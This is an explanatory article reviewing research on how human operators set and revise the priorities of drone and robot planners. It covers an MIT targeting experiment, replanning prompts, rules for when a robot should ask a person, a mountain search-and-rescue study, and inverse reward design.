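These findings need some caution because the researchers ran many comparisons. Clare counts about 36 statistical tests, and around two of them would probably look significant by chance. Under a stricter threshold that allows for this, the awareness results and the early lead in finding targets would no longer be significant. The combination group's higher ratings of its own performance and confidence would still be significant, as would the difference in how often the two adjustable groups changed their priorities.

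In the constant mission, the fixed group found 72% of targets, compared with 87% for the single-priority group and 84% for the combination group. When orders changed, all three groups found about 90%. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the pattern is the reverse of what one would expect if adjustable priorities helped mainly by keeping the planner up to date. Although the fixed group's planner could not use the new orders, its operators could respond to them by drawing search areas, trying to add tasks to a proposed schedule, or keeping the current schedule.

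Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the changing orders helped by giving people better guidance or just by reminding them of their goals. According to the thesis, one mission may also have been harder than the other, although the researchers had tried to match them.

### Three forbidden strikes

Three operators destroyed a hostile target during the ten-minute ban, all in the single-priority group. If the three violations had been distributed at random among the 30 operators, there would be about a 3% chance of all three falling in that group and about a 9% chance of all three falling in the same group, counting any of the groups. The pattern is suggestive, but three people are too few to establish its cause.

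With adjustable priorities, an operator had to make two mistakes to carry out a forbidden strike. The first was selecting hostile destruction, without which the planner gave the armed drone no strike tasks, and the second was approving the launch. Operators in the single-priority group had more chances to make the first mistake because they changed the priorities an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 in the combination group. Following only the main priority in each of the four changing orders would have required about four selections.

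Operators probably made most of the extra changes to pursue several goals with a setting that allowed only one at a time. Even the constant mission called for both tracking and destruction. Clare and colleagues think the switching probably raised the chance of error, though they also mention inexperience, poor training and poor design as possible causes. The thesis also suggests that concentrating on one goal may have made operators forget the ban.

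The fixed group had the opposite problem because its planner had no setting for the ban and kept proposing strikes while they were forbidden. All ten operators had to cancel at least one, and nine cancelled two or more, but nobody approved a forbidden strike. Operators in the two adjustable groups cancelled only one strike in total.

To obey a temporary order not to strike, operators had to use a cancel button that also changed the target's correct label from "hostile" to "unknown". Many did not restore the label when strikes became legal, so the researchers left the fixed group out of their comparison of hostile targets destroyed in the changing mission.

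Clare recommends a separate label for hostile targets that the operator is not currently allowed to destroy. If an unarmed drone must stay on its own side of a border, the planner could remove every plan that crosses the border, whatever weights the operator selects.

### Why more control need not produce better plans

An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues shows that letting people adjust a planner's priorities can even lower a plan's score. According to Clare and colleagues, six people planned missions for several drones before take-off, with known targets, values and risks. In some versions of the software, they could adjust the weights on target value, risk, missile use, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time.

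A version in which people could not change the objective function produced the best plans, judged by value and time alone. Participants later said they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered factors beyond the two in the instructions. They still gave their highest ratings to the version with the most control, and trusted its solutions more. Thomer (2007), a thesis on software of this kind, also found that a design meant to help users judge how far to trust an algorithm affected their trust, but the quality of the final plans only in some cases.

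Whether those participants planned badly depends on what the commander wanted. In the mountain pass, an operator who worries about exposure might send the drone through the valley in clear air. That choice conflicts with the commander's intent if the commander cares only about spotting the convoy, but matches it if the commander shares the worry and never mentioned it. A score based only on the written instructions would count the operator as wrong in both cases. The experiment had only six participants and no real commander, so it cannot show which case was more common.

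Even an operator who knows what the commander wants may be unable to express it through weights. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024) examine this limit of weighted sums in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*. Suppose one plan scores 1 on searching and 0 on tracking, another does the reverse, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, the mixed plan's weighted sum is always 0.45, while at least one of the other plans reaches 0.5 or more. The planner therefore never chooses the mixed plan, although a commander who needs some of each would prefer it. The weighted maximum in the paper's title can select such a plan because it scores each plan by the goal it serves worst.

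Equal weights may also fail to give goals equal influence. Three of the 20 people who could adjust the planner's priorities thought it favoured some of their selected goals over others. Clare suspects a flaw in the planner's performance or design, but differences in how widely the goals' scores vary could give the same impression. If area coverage varies from 0.3 to 0.8 between plans and fuel efficiency only from 0.50 to 0.55, almost every choice will depend on coverage.

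Operators also had trouble seeing why the planner did what it did. One person in the combination group wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Just over half of all participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves. There may have been good reasons for some of the planner's odd choices, such as a vehicle soon needing fuel, but the screen did not show them. Being able to change the weights gave operators some insight into the planner, though less than a display of its reasoning might have.

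Adjusting priorities also takes attention away from the map. In the thesis, operators who made more changes over a whole mission tended to cover more area, but those who made more changes each time they opened the planning screen tended to cover less. Clare suggests that operators who spent less effort on each plan had more time to watch the vehicles and targets. These are correlations, so the number of changes may not have caused the differences in coverage.

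### Did operators improve on the software or only correct it?

Clare and colleagues leave open whether the operators simply set better weights than the designers had, or achieved something the planner could not have achieved on its own. A small decomposition makes the question clearer. Let F be the performance with the fixed objective, P the performance with the best weights that software could set from the orders alone, and H the performance when an operator adjusts the weights. Then

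H − F = (P − F) + (H − P).

The first bracket is the gain from correcting outdated or badly chosen weights. The second is the net effect of the operator's judgement and mistakes. The experiment measured only the total, and the difference in overall performance was too small to detect. Both parts may have been small, or operators may have corrected the weights and then lost the benefit through slips and extra effort.

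The answer affects what a person should do. If the whole gain lies in the first bracket, software that receives the orders could change the weights without a person making 28 adjustments in 20 minutes. Software might also infer suitable weights from examples of a commander's choices. If operators add something beyond the orders, such as a sense that a risk has become too high, automating the adjustment would lose it.

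The fixed group is a poor baseline for judging whether the adjustments helped. Clare concedes that comparing it with the adjustable groups may be unfair when orders change, because its objective cannot change to match the new orders. The formulas also differed. The researchers chose the five adjustable quantities because they matched the measures used to judge performance, while the fixed objective scored task assignments and switching times. Any advantage of the adjustable groups could therefore come from the better-matched formula rather than from anyone's adjustments.

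A fairer test would add a group whose planner used the same five quantities and changed their weights automatically with each new order. Clare proposes a related approach, which uses computer simulations of the planner and a human operator to look for the best settings, but warns that "optimal" is hard to define in a complex mission. Even in this simple mission, someone would have to decide how to weigh fuel use against lost targets.

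## Replanning a route when terrain or threats change

A drone can start with the right priorities and still end up on the wrong route, because enemies move and new ones come into view. In *When does a Human Replan?*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2018) proposed software that keeps checking whether a route still has the balance of priorities its operator chose and prompts the operator when it may not. Their robot is simulated and crosses a flat map with obstacles and enemies, but planning a drone's flight between two points is much the same problem.

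### Choosing a trade-off by colour

In this proposal, the operator's intent is a trade-off between travelling quickly (by the shortest route), stealthily (keeping away from the enemy) and efficiently (using little fuel). Each route is a chain of short segments, each scored for distance, exposure and fuel. Adding up the segments' scores gives the route a total for each measure.

The totals have different units, so the software rescales each one against the other candidate routes:

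normalised cost = (this route's cost − lowest cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost).

On each cost, the best candidate scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The candidates include only routes where one cost can't be lowered without raising another.

The software then turns the three numbers into a mixture of red (quickly), green (stealthily) and blue (efficiently), with shares that add up to 1. A low cost earns a large share of its colour. Formally, the software looks for the mixture whose inverse, 1.01 minus each share, points in the same direction as the three normalised costs. Where an exact match exists, this works out as

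share of a colour = 1.01 − 2.03 × (its normalised cost / sum of all three).

The operator sees the candidate routes on a map, each in its own colour, beside a palette. Clicking the large green circle selects the stealthy route, and mixing red with green gives a brown route that is fairly quick and fairly stealthy. By mixing colours, the operator can show how much more one goal matters than another, which the on–off priorities in the MIT experiment did not allow.

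### A newly seen enemy position

In this example with invented numbers, a drone's candidate routes range from 10 to 20 km in length, from 0 to 10 minutes in enemy view, and from 2 to 4 litres of fuel. The operator mainly wants stealth and picks a 15 km route with 2 minutes in view. Soon after take-off, the drone's camera detects an enemy post that overlooks much of the route. The scale set at the start does not change.

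| Route | Length | Time in view | Fuel | Normalised costs | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen route at take-off | 15 km | 2 min | 3.0 l | 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 | 16%, 67%, 16% |
| Same route, enemy post found | 15 km | 8 min | 3.0 l | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 45%, 11%, 45% |
| Replanned route | 17 km | 3 min | 3.4 l | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 | 17%, 65%, 17% |

The drone is still on its route, but the route has gone from mostly green to almost no green. The software detects this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two sets of numbers and equals 1 when the directions match. Here it falls from 1 to 0.84. If the threshold were 0.95, for example, the software would prompt the operator and offer the replanned route.

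That route is longer and more exposed than the one the operator originally accepted, and it uses more fuel, yet its mixture is almost the same. A mixture shows only the proportions between length, exposure and fuel use, so it hardly changes if all three increase by a similar factor.

The same weakness can cause false alarms. *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2020) gives an example in which the operator cares a lot about speed (0.9) and little about stealth (0.1). Higher scores are better. As the enemies move away, the route's stealth score rises to 0.7 while its speed score stays at 0.9. The route is now better than the operator asked for, but its cosine similarity to the intent has fallen to about 0.85. The drone under the enemy post has nearly the same similarity, so no threshold could separate the two cases.

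The replacement measure is how far the operator's requirements would have to drop before the route met them. The fast route that has become stealthy already meets them, so there is no prompt. In the invented drone example, the requirements are the chosen route's original scores. The old route now falls 0.6 short on stealth, while the replanned route falls at most 0.2 short on any requirement, so the new measure also shows that the replanned route is a compromise.

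In an online study, 47 people ranked four routes on each of nine maps by how well they matched a stated intent. Their average rankings correlated strongly (0.91) with those from the new measure. But nothing on the maps moved, and the old measure ranked the routes in the same order on eight of the nine maps. The study supports using the new measure to compare routes, but it does not show that the measure prompts at better moments.

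### Three prompts and a pause button

While the robot travels, its planner keeps computing new routes, each in less than two seconds. When prompted, the operator sees the current route as a dashed line and the new one as a solid line, and chooses between them. The 2018 proposal has three kinds of prompt and a "Pause and Replan" button.

| Prompt | What it catches | What it misses | How often it interrupts |
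|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | Anything the operator can spot on the map, including matters the costs ignore | Changes that do their damage between prompts | Every so many seconds, needed or not |
| On departure from intent | A change in distance, exposure or fuel that shifts the mixture | New priorities, anything outside the three costs, and costs that rise in proportion | More often with a strict threshold or fast-moving enemies |
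| When a route of a different shape appears | A way round the other side of an obstacle, even if the colours match | Better routes on the same side | Whenever the old and new routes pass an obstacle on different sides |
| Operator's own stop | New orders, and doubts that no formula covers | Everything that happens while the operator is looking elsewhere | Never |

The departure prompt comes closest to detecting a mismatch when conditions change, but it compares the route with the operator's chosen mixture, not with the best route still available. If enemies now overlook every route, the prompt appears even though switching would not help. In a follow-up paper, exposure on the stretch already travelled also counts, so a drone that has spent a long time in view could keep triggering the prompt even though no new route can undo that exposure.

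Under the third prompt, two routes have different shapes if one can't be slid onto the other without crossing an obstacle. The abstract describes this prompt as one for better routes, but the detailed definition requires only a different shape. The prompt suits a ground robot among buildings more than a drone, which can often fly over them. For a drone, the obstacles that matter would be closed airspace or ridges too high to fly over.

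Shaikh and Goodrich worried about annoying the operator, so they planned to allow only one departure or shape prompt between timed prompts. In *Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning* (2026), a simulated drone reconsidered its route about 46 times per mission. It did this whenever new measurements had changed its picture of the area enough, and it adopted a new route only when the expected gain in information justified it. Software can make these checks without the operator noticing, but some limit on prompts is clearly necessary, because a person who had to approve each check would have little time for anything else.

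Of the four, only the pause button lets the operator respond directly to changed priorities, by pressing it as soon as new orders arrive. A pause is harder to provide in the air than on the ground, where a robot can stand still. A fixed-wing drone must keep moving, and an abrupt turn near a slope can be dangerous. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) proposes checking each operator command against terrain, separation and the aircraft's flight limits before the drone carries it out.

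### What users thought of the prompts

The 2018 paper did not test the prompts with users. Shaikh and Goodrich ran in-house simulations, called them promising, and planned a user study.

In *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2019) showed 50 online participants still images of a robot that had stopped to ask for advice, with three images for each kind of prompt. The study used "safely", meaning clear of obstacles, in place of the earlier "efficiently". Participants rated, from 1 (most favourable) to 5, how satisfied they were that the robot had asked and how likely they were to recommend the new route.

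Timed prompts averaged 2.87, close to neutral, while shape prompts averaged 1.81. The paper gives 1.82 for departure prompts, but the six scores in its table average about 2.01. Participants were significantly less satisfied with timed prompts than with shape or departure prompts, and their satisfaction with those two did not differ significantly.

Satisfaction differed widely between the timed images, which the averages don't show. It was 2.04 for the first, about as good as for the other prompts, but worse for the other two, at 3.42 and 3.32. People seem to have minded being asked on a schedule less than being asked when there was little reason to change the route.

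No participant supervised a moving robot or had other work to interrupt, and the study left out the pause button. It also couldn't show how often each prompt would miss a change that mattered. Timed prompts may be more useful than the ratings suggest, because they are the only automatic prompts that can reveal a problem outside the three costs.

### When a question is worth asking

All three prompts lack a price for the operator's attention. Let p be the probability that the plan no longer fits, L the loss from carrying on if it doesn't, and c the cost of asking, in the same units as L. Carrying on has an expected loss of pL. If the answer always corrects the plan, asking costs only c, so the drone should ask when

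pL > c.

For the drone above the mountain pass, fog would lower the ridge route's chance of spotting the convoy by 25 percentage points. With a 20% chance of fog, asking can raise the chance of spotting the convoy by at most 0.2 × 25 = 5 percentage points on average. If waiting for a reply would lower that chance by more than 5 points, the drone should carry on without asking.

Unreliable answers are less useful, and sometimes useless. Suppose the person who replies is right 80% of the time, in fog or clear air. Following the reply gains 0.25 in the 16% of cases where there is fog and the reply is right, an average gain of 0.04. It loses 0.3 in the 16% of cases where the air is clear and the reply wrongly sends the drone into the valley, an average loss of 0.048. The drone would do better to ignore the reply. Even if asking has no drawbacks of its own, it helps only when replies are right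 more than about 83% of the time. A commander at a distant headquarters may well know less about fog in the pass than the drone does, but is a much better source on whether staying unseen now matters more.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) traces the rule to Ronald Howard's work on the value of information and applies it to a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The simulated person gives a correct answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% and a wrong one 5%. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

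They then gave the choice to six open models that handle images and text. None changed how often it asked based on the cost of a question. Three always asked, whatever the stated cost, and another asked in fewer than a third of cases even when the cost was low. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right, so p should come from a record of past accuracy. These models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

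In a model of agents that share one busy person, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) finds that agents should search longer before asking when the penalty for a question is higher. In its worked case, an agent should ask at once if the penalty is low, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) instead sets a high penalty for interrupting just after each question and lowers it over time. That would space out prompts more flexibly than requiring a timed prompt between any two others, since an urgent change could still trigger a prompt.

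The rule can miss a change in priorities, because a drone that hasn't heard about the change calculates L from the old ones. Designers can account for this by assuming that orders sometimes change without the drone's knowledge. Suppose there is a 5% chance per hour that the commander now wants the drone to stay unseen, and that flying the old plan would then cause a loss of 0.3. The expected loss exceeds the 0.02 penalty for asking after about 80 minutes, so the drone should ask about priorities roughly that often, even if its sensors detect nothing new. This is again a timed prompt, but its interval is set by the probability of a change and the loss it would cause.

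### What the three costs leave out

None of the three criteria measures what the drone sees. A route can be short, hidden and fuel-efficient because it stays behind a hill, where the camera can't see the road. That might not matter for a delivery flight, but it defeats the purpose of a surveillance flight. A planner could add a fourth criterion that penalizes poor coverage, though somebody would still have to define which observations count.

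The normalised scores don't show whether any route is good enough. If every candidate spends between 8 and 10 minutes in enemy view, the one with 8 minutes scores a perfect 0 for exposure. It then appears in the palette as the stealthy choice, though a commander who saw the actual figure might cancel the flight. The method also handles deadlines poorly, because a report that arrives after the convoy has passed is useless however much fuel the drone saved.

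The palette also leaves out the reason for a preference. If the commander wants stealth only so that the convoy doesn't turn back, stealth loses most of its value once the convoy is in the pass and can't turn back. A drone following a fixed shade of green would stay hidden when it should move closer. In Holder's scale of instructions, "go there stealthily" is only a performance condition. The palette also takes the destination as given, but the commander's purpose may require the drone to abandon it.

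### Drones that replan in flight

Recent planners adjust the trade-off during a flight, but mostly without consulting anyone. Petit and Lussier Desbiens (2026), in *MOAR Planner*, describe a power-line inspection drone that scores routes on safety, time and energy. It rates four risks from 0 to 1 and multiplies its starting weights by these factors, then rescales them to add up to 1:

- safety: 1 + (½ wind + ¼ radio link + ¼ position fix − battery)
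- time: 1 − (½ wind + ¼ radio link + ¼ position fix − battery)
- energy: 1 + ½ wind + ½ battery

If the weights start equal, a wind risk of 0.8 changes them to 41% for safety, 18% for time and 41% for energy. If the battery risk then rises to 0.4, it cancels the wind's effect in the first two formulas, and safety and time are equal again at 28% each. The engineers decided before the flight whether a drone in strong wind with a draining battery should hurry or keep its distance, which is a judgement about the mission. The planner takes about a hundredth of a second to find a new route, so it can respond to a gust far faster than a person could answer a prompt.

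Poissant, Lussier Desbiens and colleagues (2025), in *ARENA*, extended this planner to three dimensions. Their version generates a set of trade-off routes and normalises their scores on each objective with the same formula as the colour palette. It then chooses a route automatically based on current risks, using a weighted maximum instead of a weighted sum, whereas the palette leaves the choice to a person. On a mock power line, the drone flew both an energy-saving route between the structures and a safer one farther from them.

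Automatic replanning is clearly enough for some changes. In *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees* (2026), a simulated drone diverts around an advancing storm front, and no commander would plausibly want the drone to fly through the storm. An enemy post is different because the right detour depends on how much delay the commander will accept to keep the drone hidden.

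Software can now take such preferences in ordinary language. *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning* (Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) used language models to plan routes around no-fly zones from requests such as keeping as far from hazards as possible. The best planner, which had a memory of earlier plans and a second model as reviewer, produced valid routes 94% of the time. The models followed the preference less consistently. When the request was for clearance, adding the memory and reviewer increased one model's average clearance from 5.58 to 6.07 km but cut another's from 5.88 to 4.52 km, perhaps because the reviewer favored valid routes over distance from hazards. The system plans before take-off, so an operator whose priorities change in flight would need a new plan.

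An operator's corrections can also reveal preferences that nobody wrote down. In *Learning Semantic Priorities for Autonomous Target Search*, Lodel, Wilde and colleagues (2026) recorded where simulated experts redirected a search robot and estimated how much weight the experts gave to nearby objects, such as desks in a search for office workers. The robot then used those weights each time it replanned, and found targets sooner than a robot that only tried to cover the most ground. In the 2018 design, an operator who uses the pause button to reject a route changes only that journey, but a record of these rejections could reveal which factors the planner weighs wrongly.

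## Teaching a search drone what matters in mountain terrain and weather

A rescue team rarely has time to correct a drone's route repeatedly or to choose a weight for every kind of ground. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, describe RINAO, software that estimates these weights from a few marks on a map. The operator draws areas, taps places and picks phrases, and the software calculates the value of searching each part of the landscape.

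### The missing hiker

The test scenario draws on Hunter Ray's experience as a volunteer rescuer in Boulder County, Colorado. At 6 a.m. on 11 October, a rescuer gets a text message asking for help finding an overdue backpacker in the Indian Peaks Wilderness. The missing man is 23, in "OK" shape, and may have been trying to reach Pawnee Peak. Someone noticed his car two days earlier at an unusual starting point for that climb. He recently went through a breakup, so searchers should look closely at the cliffs in case he is suicidal.

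The previous day brought unexpected snow and high winds. The wind there usually comes from the west, so the hiker may have sheltered somewhere protected on its western side. Searchers have found two recent campsites, one in a northern valley and one in a southern valley. Another team has the northern valley, and the rescuer is assigned a hasty search of the southern one. A hasty search is a rapid sweep along trails and similar lines.

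In the mountain pass example, fog changed what the drone's camera could see, whereas here the weather changes where the hiker is likely to be. The purpose is still to find him, but a sweep of the trails could now miss him if he is sheltering in the trees behind a ridge. This change in conditions is hard for a drone to detect by itself because the wind that matters blew the day before, and the drone's instruments may record calm air by the time it takes off.

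### How marks on a map become weights

RINAO divides the search area into square cells, 100 metres wide in the study. Public map data supplies six features: roads, trails, structures, bodies of water, tree cover, and flow lines, meaning streams and other channels that carry water. Each cell gets a number for each feature, which falls with distance:

feature value = e^(−distance / cell width).

A cell on a trail scores 1 for trails. A cell 100 metres away scores 0.37, and one 300 metres away scores 0.05.

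The operator can then add several kinds of input, in any number.

| Input | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch and phrase | Outline a field and choose "Go", "west" and the field | Creates a new feature, with a starting weight of 1.5 |
| Priority | Select trails, or a sketched area | Raises the starting weight to 6 |
| Point to visit | Tap a promising cell | Shifts the weights in favour of that cell's features |
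| Point to avoid | Tap an unpromising cell | Shifts the weights against that cell's features |

The phrases cover eight compass directions plus "inside", "near" and "outside". "North of the field" has no sharp edge, so the software gives each cell a probability of fitting the phrase and uses that as the feature value. A cell's value is then a weighted sum, like the scores in the MIT experiment, except that the software estimates the weights and the operator doesn't set them by hand:

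value = sum of (weight × feature value).

The weights on the six map features start at 0 with a wide margin of uncertainty, since the software has no reason to assume that an operator cares about streams. Tapped points then revise them. If a cell has value r, RINAO takes the chance that the operator would mark it for a visit, and not for avoidance, to be

p = e^r / (1 + e^r).

It looks for the weights that best explain the operator's marks without moving too far from the starting weights.

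Operators sometimes tap the wrong place, or tap the right place for a reason that isn't on the map. RINAO therefore treats each mark as having a 90% chance of meaning what it appears to mean, which changes the chance of a visit mark from p to 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). For a cell with a value of −6, this raises the chance from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 10, so a single stray tap can't change the weights much. But the software can't distinguish a deliberate exception from a slip, so if an operator taps a bare slope because a witness saw a light there, it discounts that tap too.

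### Two cells before and after the storm

The weighted sum can be worked out by hand, for example for two invented cells. The first is on an exposed trail west of a ridge, 300 metres from the nearest trees. The second is in woods east of the ridge, 200 metres from the trail. For a hasty search after a calm night, the operator makes trails the only priority and taps no points. The trail cell is then worth 6 × 1 = 6 and the wooded cell 6 × 0.135 = 0.81.

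After hearing about the storm, the operator also makes tree cover a priority, sketches the ridge, and adds "Go east of the ridge".

| Feature | Weight | Trail cell | Wooded cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trails | 6 | 6 × 1 = 6.00 | 6 × 0.135 = 0.81 |
| Tree cover | 6 | 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 | 6 × 1 = 6.00 |
| East of the ridge | 1.5 | 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.08 | 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 |
| Value | | 6.38 | 8.16 |

The wooded cell now ranks above the trail cell. A drone still using the calm-weather weights would go to the trail cell first, which is worse by 1.78 under the operator's new values. The calculation has no terms for snow or wind, so the operator accounted for them through the values given to trees and one side of a ridge.

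RINAO includes no-fly zones in the same sum, which is a weakness. When an operator draws a zone, RINAO adds a prioritised instruction to go outside it. With the starting weights, a bare cell outside the zone is worth about 6, while a cell inside it that lies on both a prioritised trail and a prioritised stream is worth about 12. A planner that used only these values could send the drone into the zone. If the zone exists because a rescue helicopter is working there, the planner should treat it as a fixed limit, like the ban on strikes in the MIT experiment.

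### Ten rescuers and one scenario

Ten public safety experts with a median of 13.5 years' experience tried the system on a tablet. All had basic training, plus either a US drone pilot's certificate or a course in managing search and rescue incidents. The map they used covered 39 square kilometres of wilderness, divided into nearly 4,000 cells.

They used it very differently. One entered a single phrase, two priorities and six points, while another entered nine phrases, ten priorities and 190 points. They also expressed the order to search the southern valley in different ways. Some told the drone to go inside the southern valley, one told it not to go inside the northern valley, and another drew a no-fly zone over the northern valley. Those inputs might produce similar maps that morning, but they mean different things. If the hiker's tracks turned out to lead north, the drone should drop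 a preference for the south but still obey a no-fly zone.

Ray and colleagues needed to measure how well the software had captured what each expert wanted. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) had argued that people teach a machine more efficiently when they can see the gaps in its model of their goals. They later developed a test of how closely the model matches those goals. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, their analysis found two separate components, which they called feature alignment and policy alignment.

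Feature alignment measures how far the software prioritizes the same features as the expert, in the same order. The expert lists the features that matter and ranks them. Each feature counts as one item, and so does each ranking of one feature above another. The score is the number of items that the expert's list and the software's list share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose an expert ranks trails above streams, while the software ranks trails first, streams second and woods third. They share two features and one ranking out of six distinct items, so the score is 0.5. The experts listed and ranked features once from memory and once with a list of features in front of them.

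Policy alignment is whether the software would make the same choices as the expert. Each expert drew ideal routes from four launch sites, and the researchers compared the value these routes collected on the inferred map with the value the planner's routes collected. The experts also chose between pairs of ready-made routes. They then rated 21 places from −1 (avoid) to 2 (important to visit), an extra measure that is not part of the Sanneman and Shah test.

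### Marks compared with example routes

The study compared RINAO with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. A person supplies example routes, and the software searches for weights that would make those routes good choices. Ray and colleagues used a well-known 2004 version, which adjusts the weights until the planner's routes pass trails, streams and other features about as often as the expert's do. It had the same map features and sketches as RINAO, but learned from drawn routes instead of tapped points.

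In the results below, the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were really equally good.

| Measure | RINAO | Inverse reinforcement learning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features listed from memory (1 is best) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Features ranked from a list (1 is best) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Expert's ideal routes (1 is best) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
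| Choices between routes (1 is best) | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Error in rating places (0 is best) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |
| Average computing time | 1.74 s | 13.97 s | |

RINAO was about eight times faster and needed only about 1.6% as much point data, because a tap supplies one point while a route across a wilderness is a long chain of them. Speed matters when an operator revises the inputs repeatedly, as one expert did 17 times. The experts also had trouble supplying routes. One said it was hard to choose a single flight path because searchers adjust their paths as they see the terrain.

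The evidence that RINAO captured the experts' values better is much weaker. Three of the five differences in alignment could easily be due to chance in a group of ten, and a fourth, for features listed from memory, is tiny. The fifth is the error in rating places, which is calculated by dividing each squared error by the method's own variance. A miss of one step counts as 0.5 if the variance is 2 but only 0.1 if it is 10, so a method can lower its error by reporting more uncertainty. Ray and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the two methods handle uncertainty.

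Neither method matched the experts closely. On RINAO's map, an expert's ideal routes collected on average only 45% as much value as the planner's routes. Part of the gap in the lists came from the experts, one of whom listed "footprints", which no map contains. But peaks and ridges were the features the experts most often wanted that the software lacked. That omission is serious after a westerly storm, because a hiker may shelter behind a ridge. RINAO had no elevation data, so it could not distinguish the sheltered side of a mountain from the windy side unless the operator drew it.

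The experts still liked the system, giving it an average of 73 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey on which 68 or more is above average. They scored it highest on being usable without technical help (3.4 out of 4) and lowest on how confident they felt using it (2.4). Most had practised for less than an hour. Several found the display of inferred values useful, which fits Sanneman and Shah's argument about showing people the gaps. The display also drew some operators' attention to streams and gullies they had not noticed on the ordinary map.

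### Where the aircraft and the weather come in

In the RINAO study, a simulated planner produced the routes by moving around a grid collecting value, and no drone flew. With weights learned from one expert's example routes, the planner crossed the expert's keep-out zone to follow a trail. In another case, the expert drew routes up one valley but had prioritised a lower valley, and both methods sent the planner to the lower one. The expert's routes and priorities conflicted, and no formula could determine which the expert meant.

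The model did not include weather either. The general method can include changing factors such as wind speed, but the six features in the study included none. The storm could affect the software only through the experts' judgement after they heard about it in the briefing. Every expert was told about the storm, so the study can't show how much it altered anyone's map. A fairer test of adaptation would have the experts mark the map for calm weather first, then tell them about the snow and wind and see what they changed.

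The magazine Aerospace America describes a trial of related software, Ray's search program SAFARI, at the University of Colorado Boulder. In the trial, 34 people used real drones to look for six traffic cones that stood in for radioactive debris. They had 40 minutes, during which they also did distracting side tasks and received radio messages with clues about where the cones were. They could let the drone search from a map of inferred values, give it waypoints to connect, or steer it with a joystick. People who used the value map found more cones, were more aware of the situation and considered the operation less complex.

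That is encouraging, particularly as half the participants had never operated a drone. But Ray has founded a company to sell a product based on the same ideas. If participants chose their own mode, the more capable ones may also have preferred the map. And the test took place on a university campus in summer, in conditions very different from those on a mountain after a snowstorm.

### Why a goal is evidence only about the conditions its author had in mind

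A set of weights can describe an operator's wishes accurately on a calm day but poorly after a storm. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by treating the goal a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than a definition of it, and interpreting that evidence in light of the conditions the designer had in mind.

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her formula leaves out lava. When the robot later meets lava, it drives in because the formula gives no penalty for doing so. Alice never decided that lava was acceptable. A formula that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour where she tested the robot, so we can't infer her view of lava from the formula she chose.

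Suppose w is a possible set of true weights. The method judges its plausibility by

P(w | stated goal) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × V) / Z.

P(w) is how plausible the weights were beforehand. V is how good the robot's behaviour would be, judged by those weights, if it followed the stated goal in the *original* conditions. β is how skilled the designer is assumed to be at writing goals, and Z adjusts for how well other stated goals would have done by the same weights. If the original conditions had no lava, changing the weight on lava changes neither V nor Z, so the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

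The same reasoning applies to the hiker. Suppose an operator sets the weights on a calm day, and a storm then leaves some ground wind-battered. The operator might want the drone to avoid that ground, because a hiker would have left it for shelter, or to search it first, because anyone still there is in the most danger. The weights don't favour either view, because no ground was wind-battered when the operator set them. To compare two invented routes, we can assume that the weight on wind-battered ground is equally likely to be −5, 0 or +5.

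| Weight on wind-battered ground | Exposed trail | Sheltered path |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| +5 | 11 | 4 |

A drone that takes the old goal literally uses a weight of 0 and flies the exposed trail. A drone that is uncertain about the weight but averages over the three possibilities makes the same choice, because the trail's average score is again 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot pick the route with the highest worst-case score. Here that is the sheltered path, whose worst score is 4, compared with 1 for the trail.

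The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid world. The designer's version was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the ground in the robot's version was lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the goal literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into the familiar types, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target. A search drone could fail in a similar way if its software had to label a snow-covered gully as a trail, a stream or woodland.

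Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids an unexpected pot of gold. If the true weight in the example is +5, the sheltered path gives up 7 points. For a rescue drone, this caution could defeat the purpose of the search, because the hiker may be on the unfamiliar ground. The researchers expected that asking the designer would be the better use of the uncertainty.

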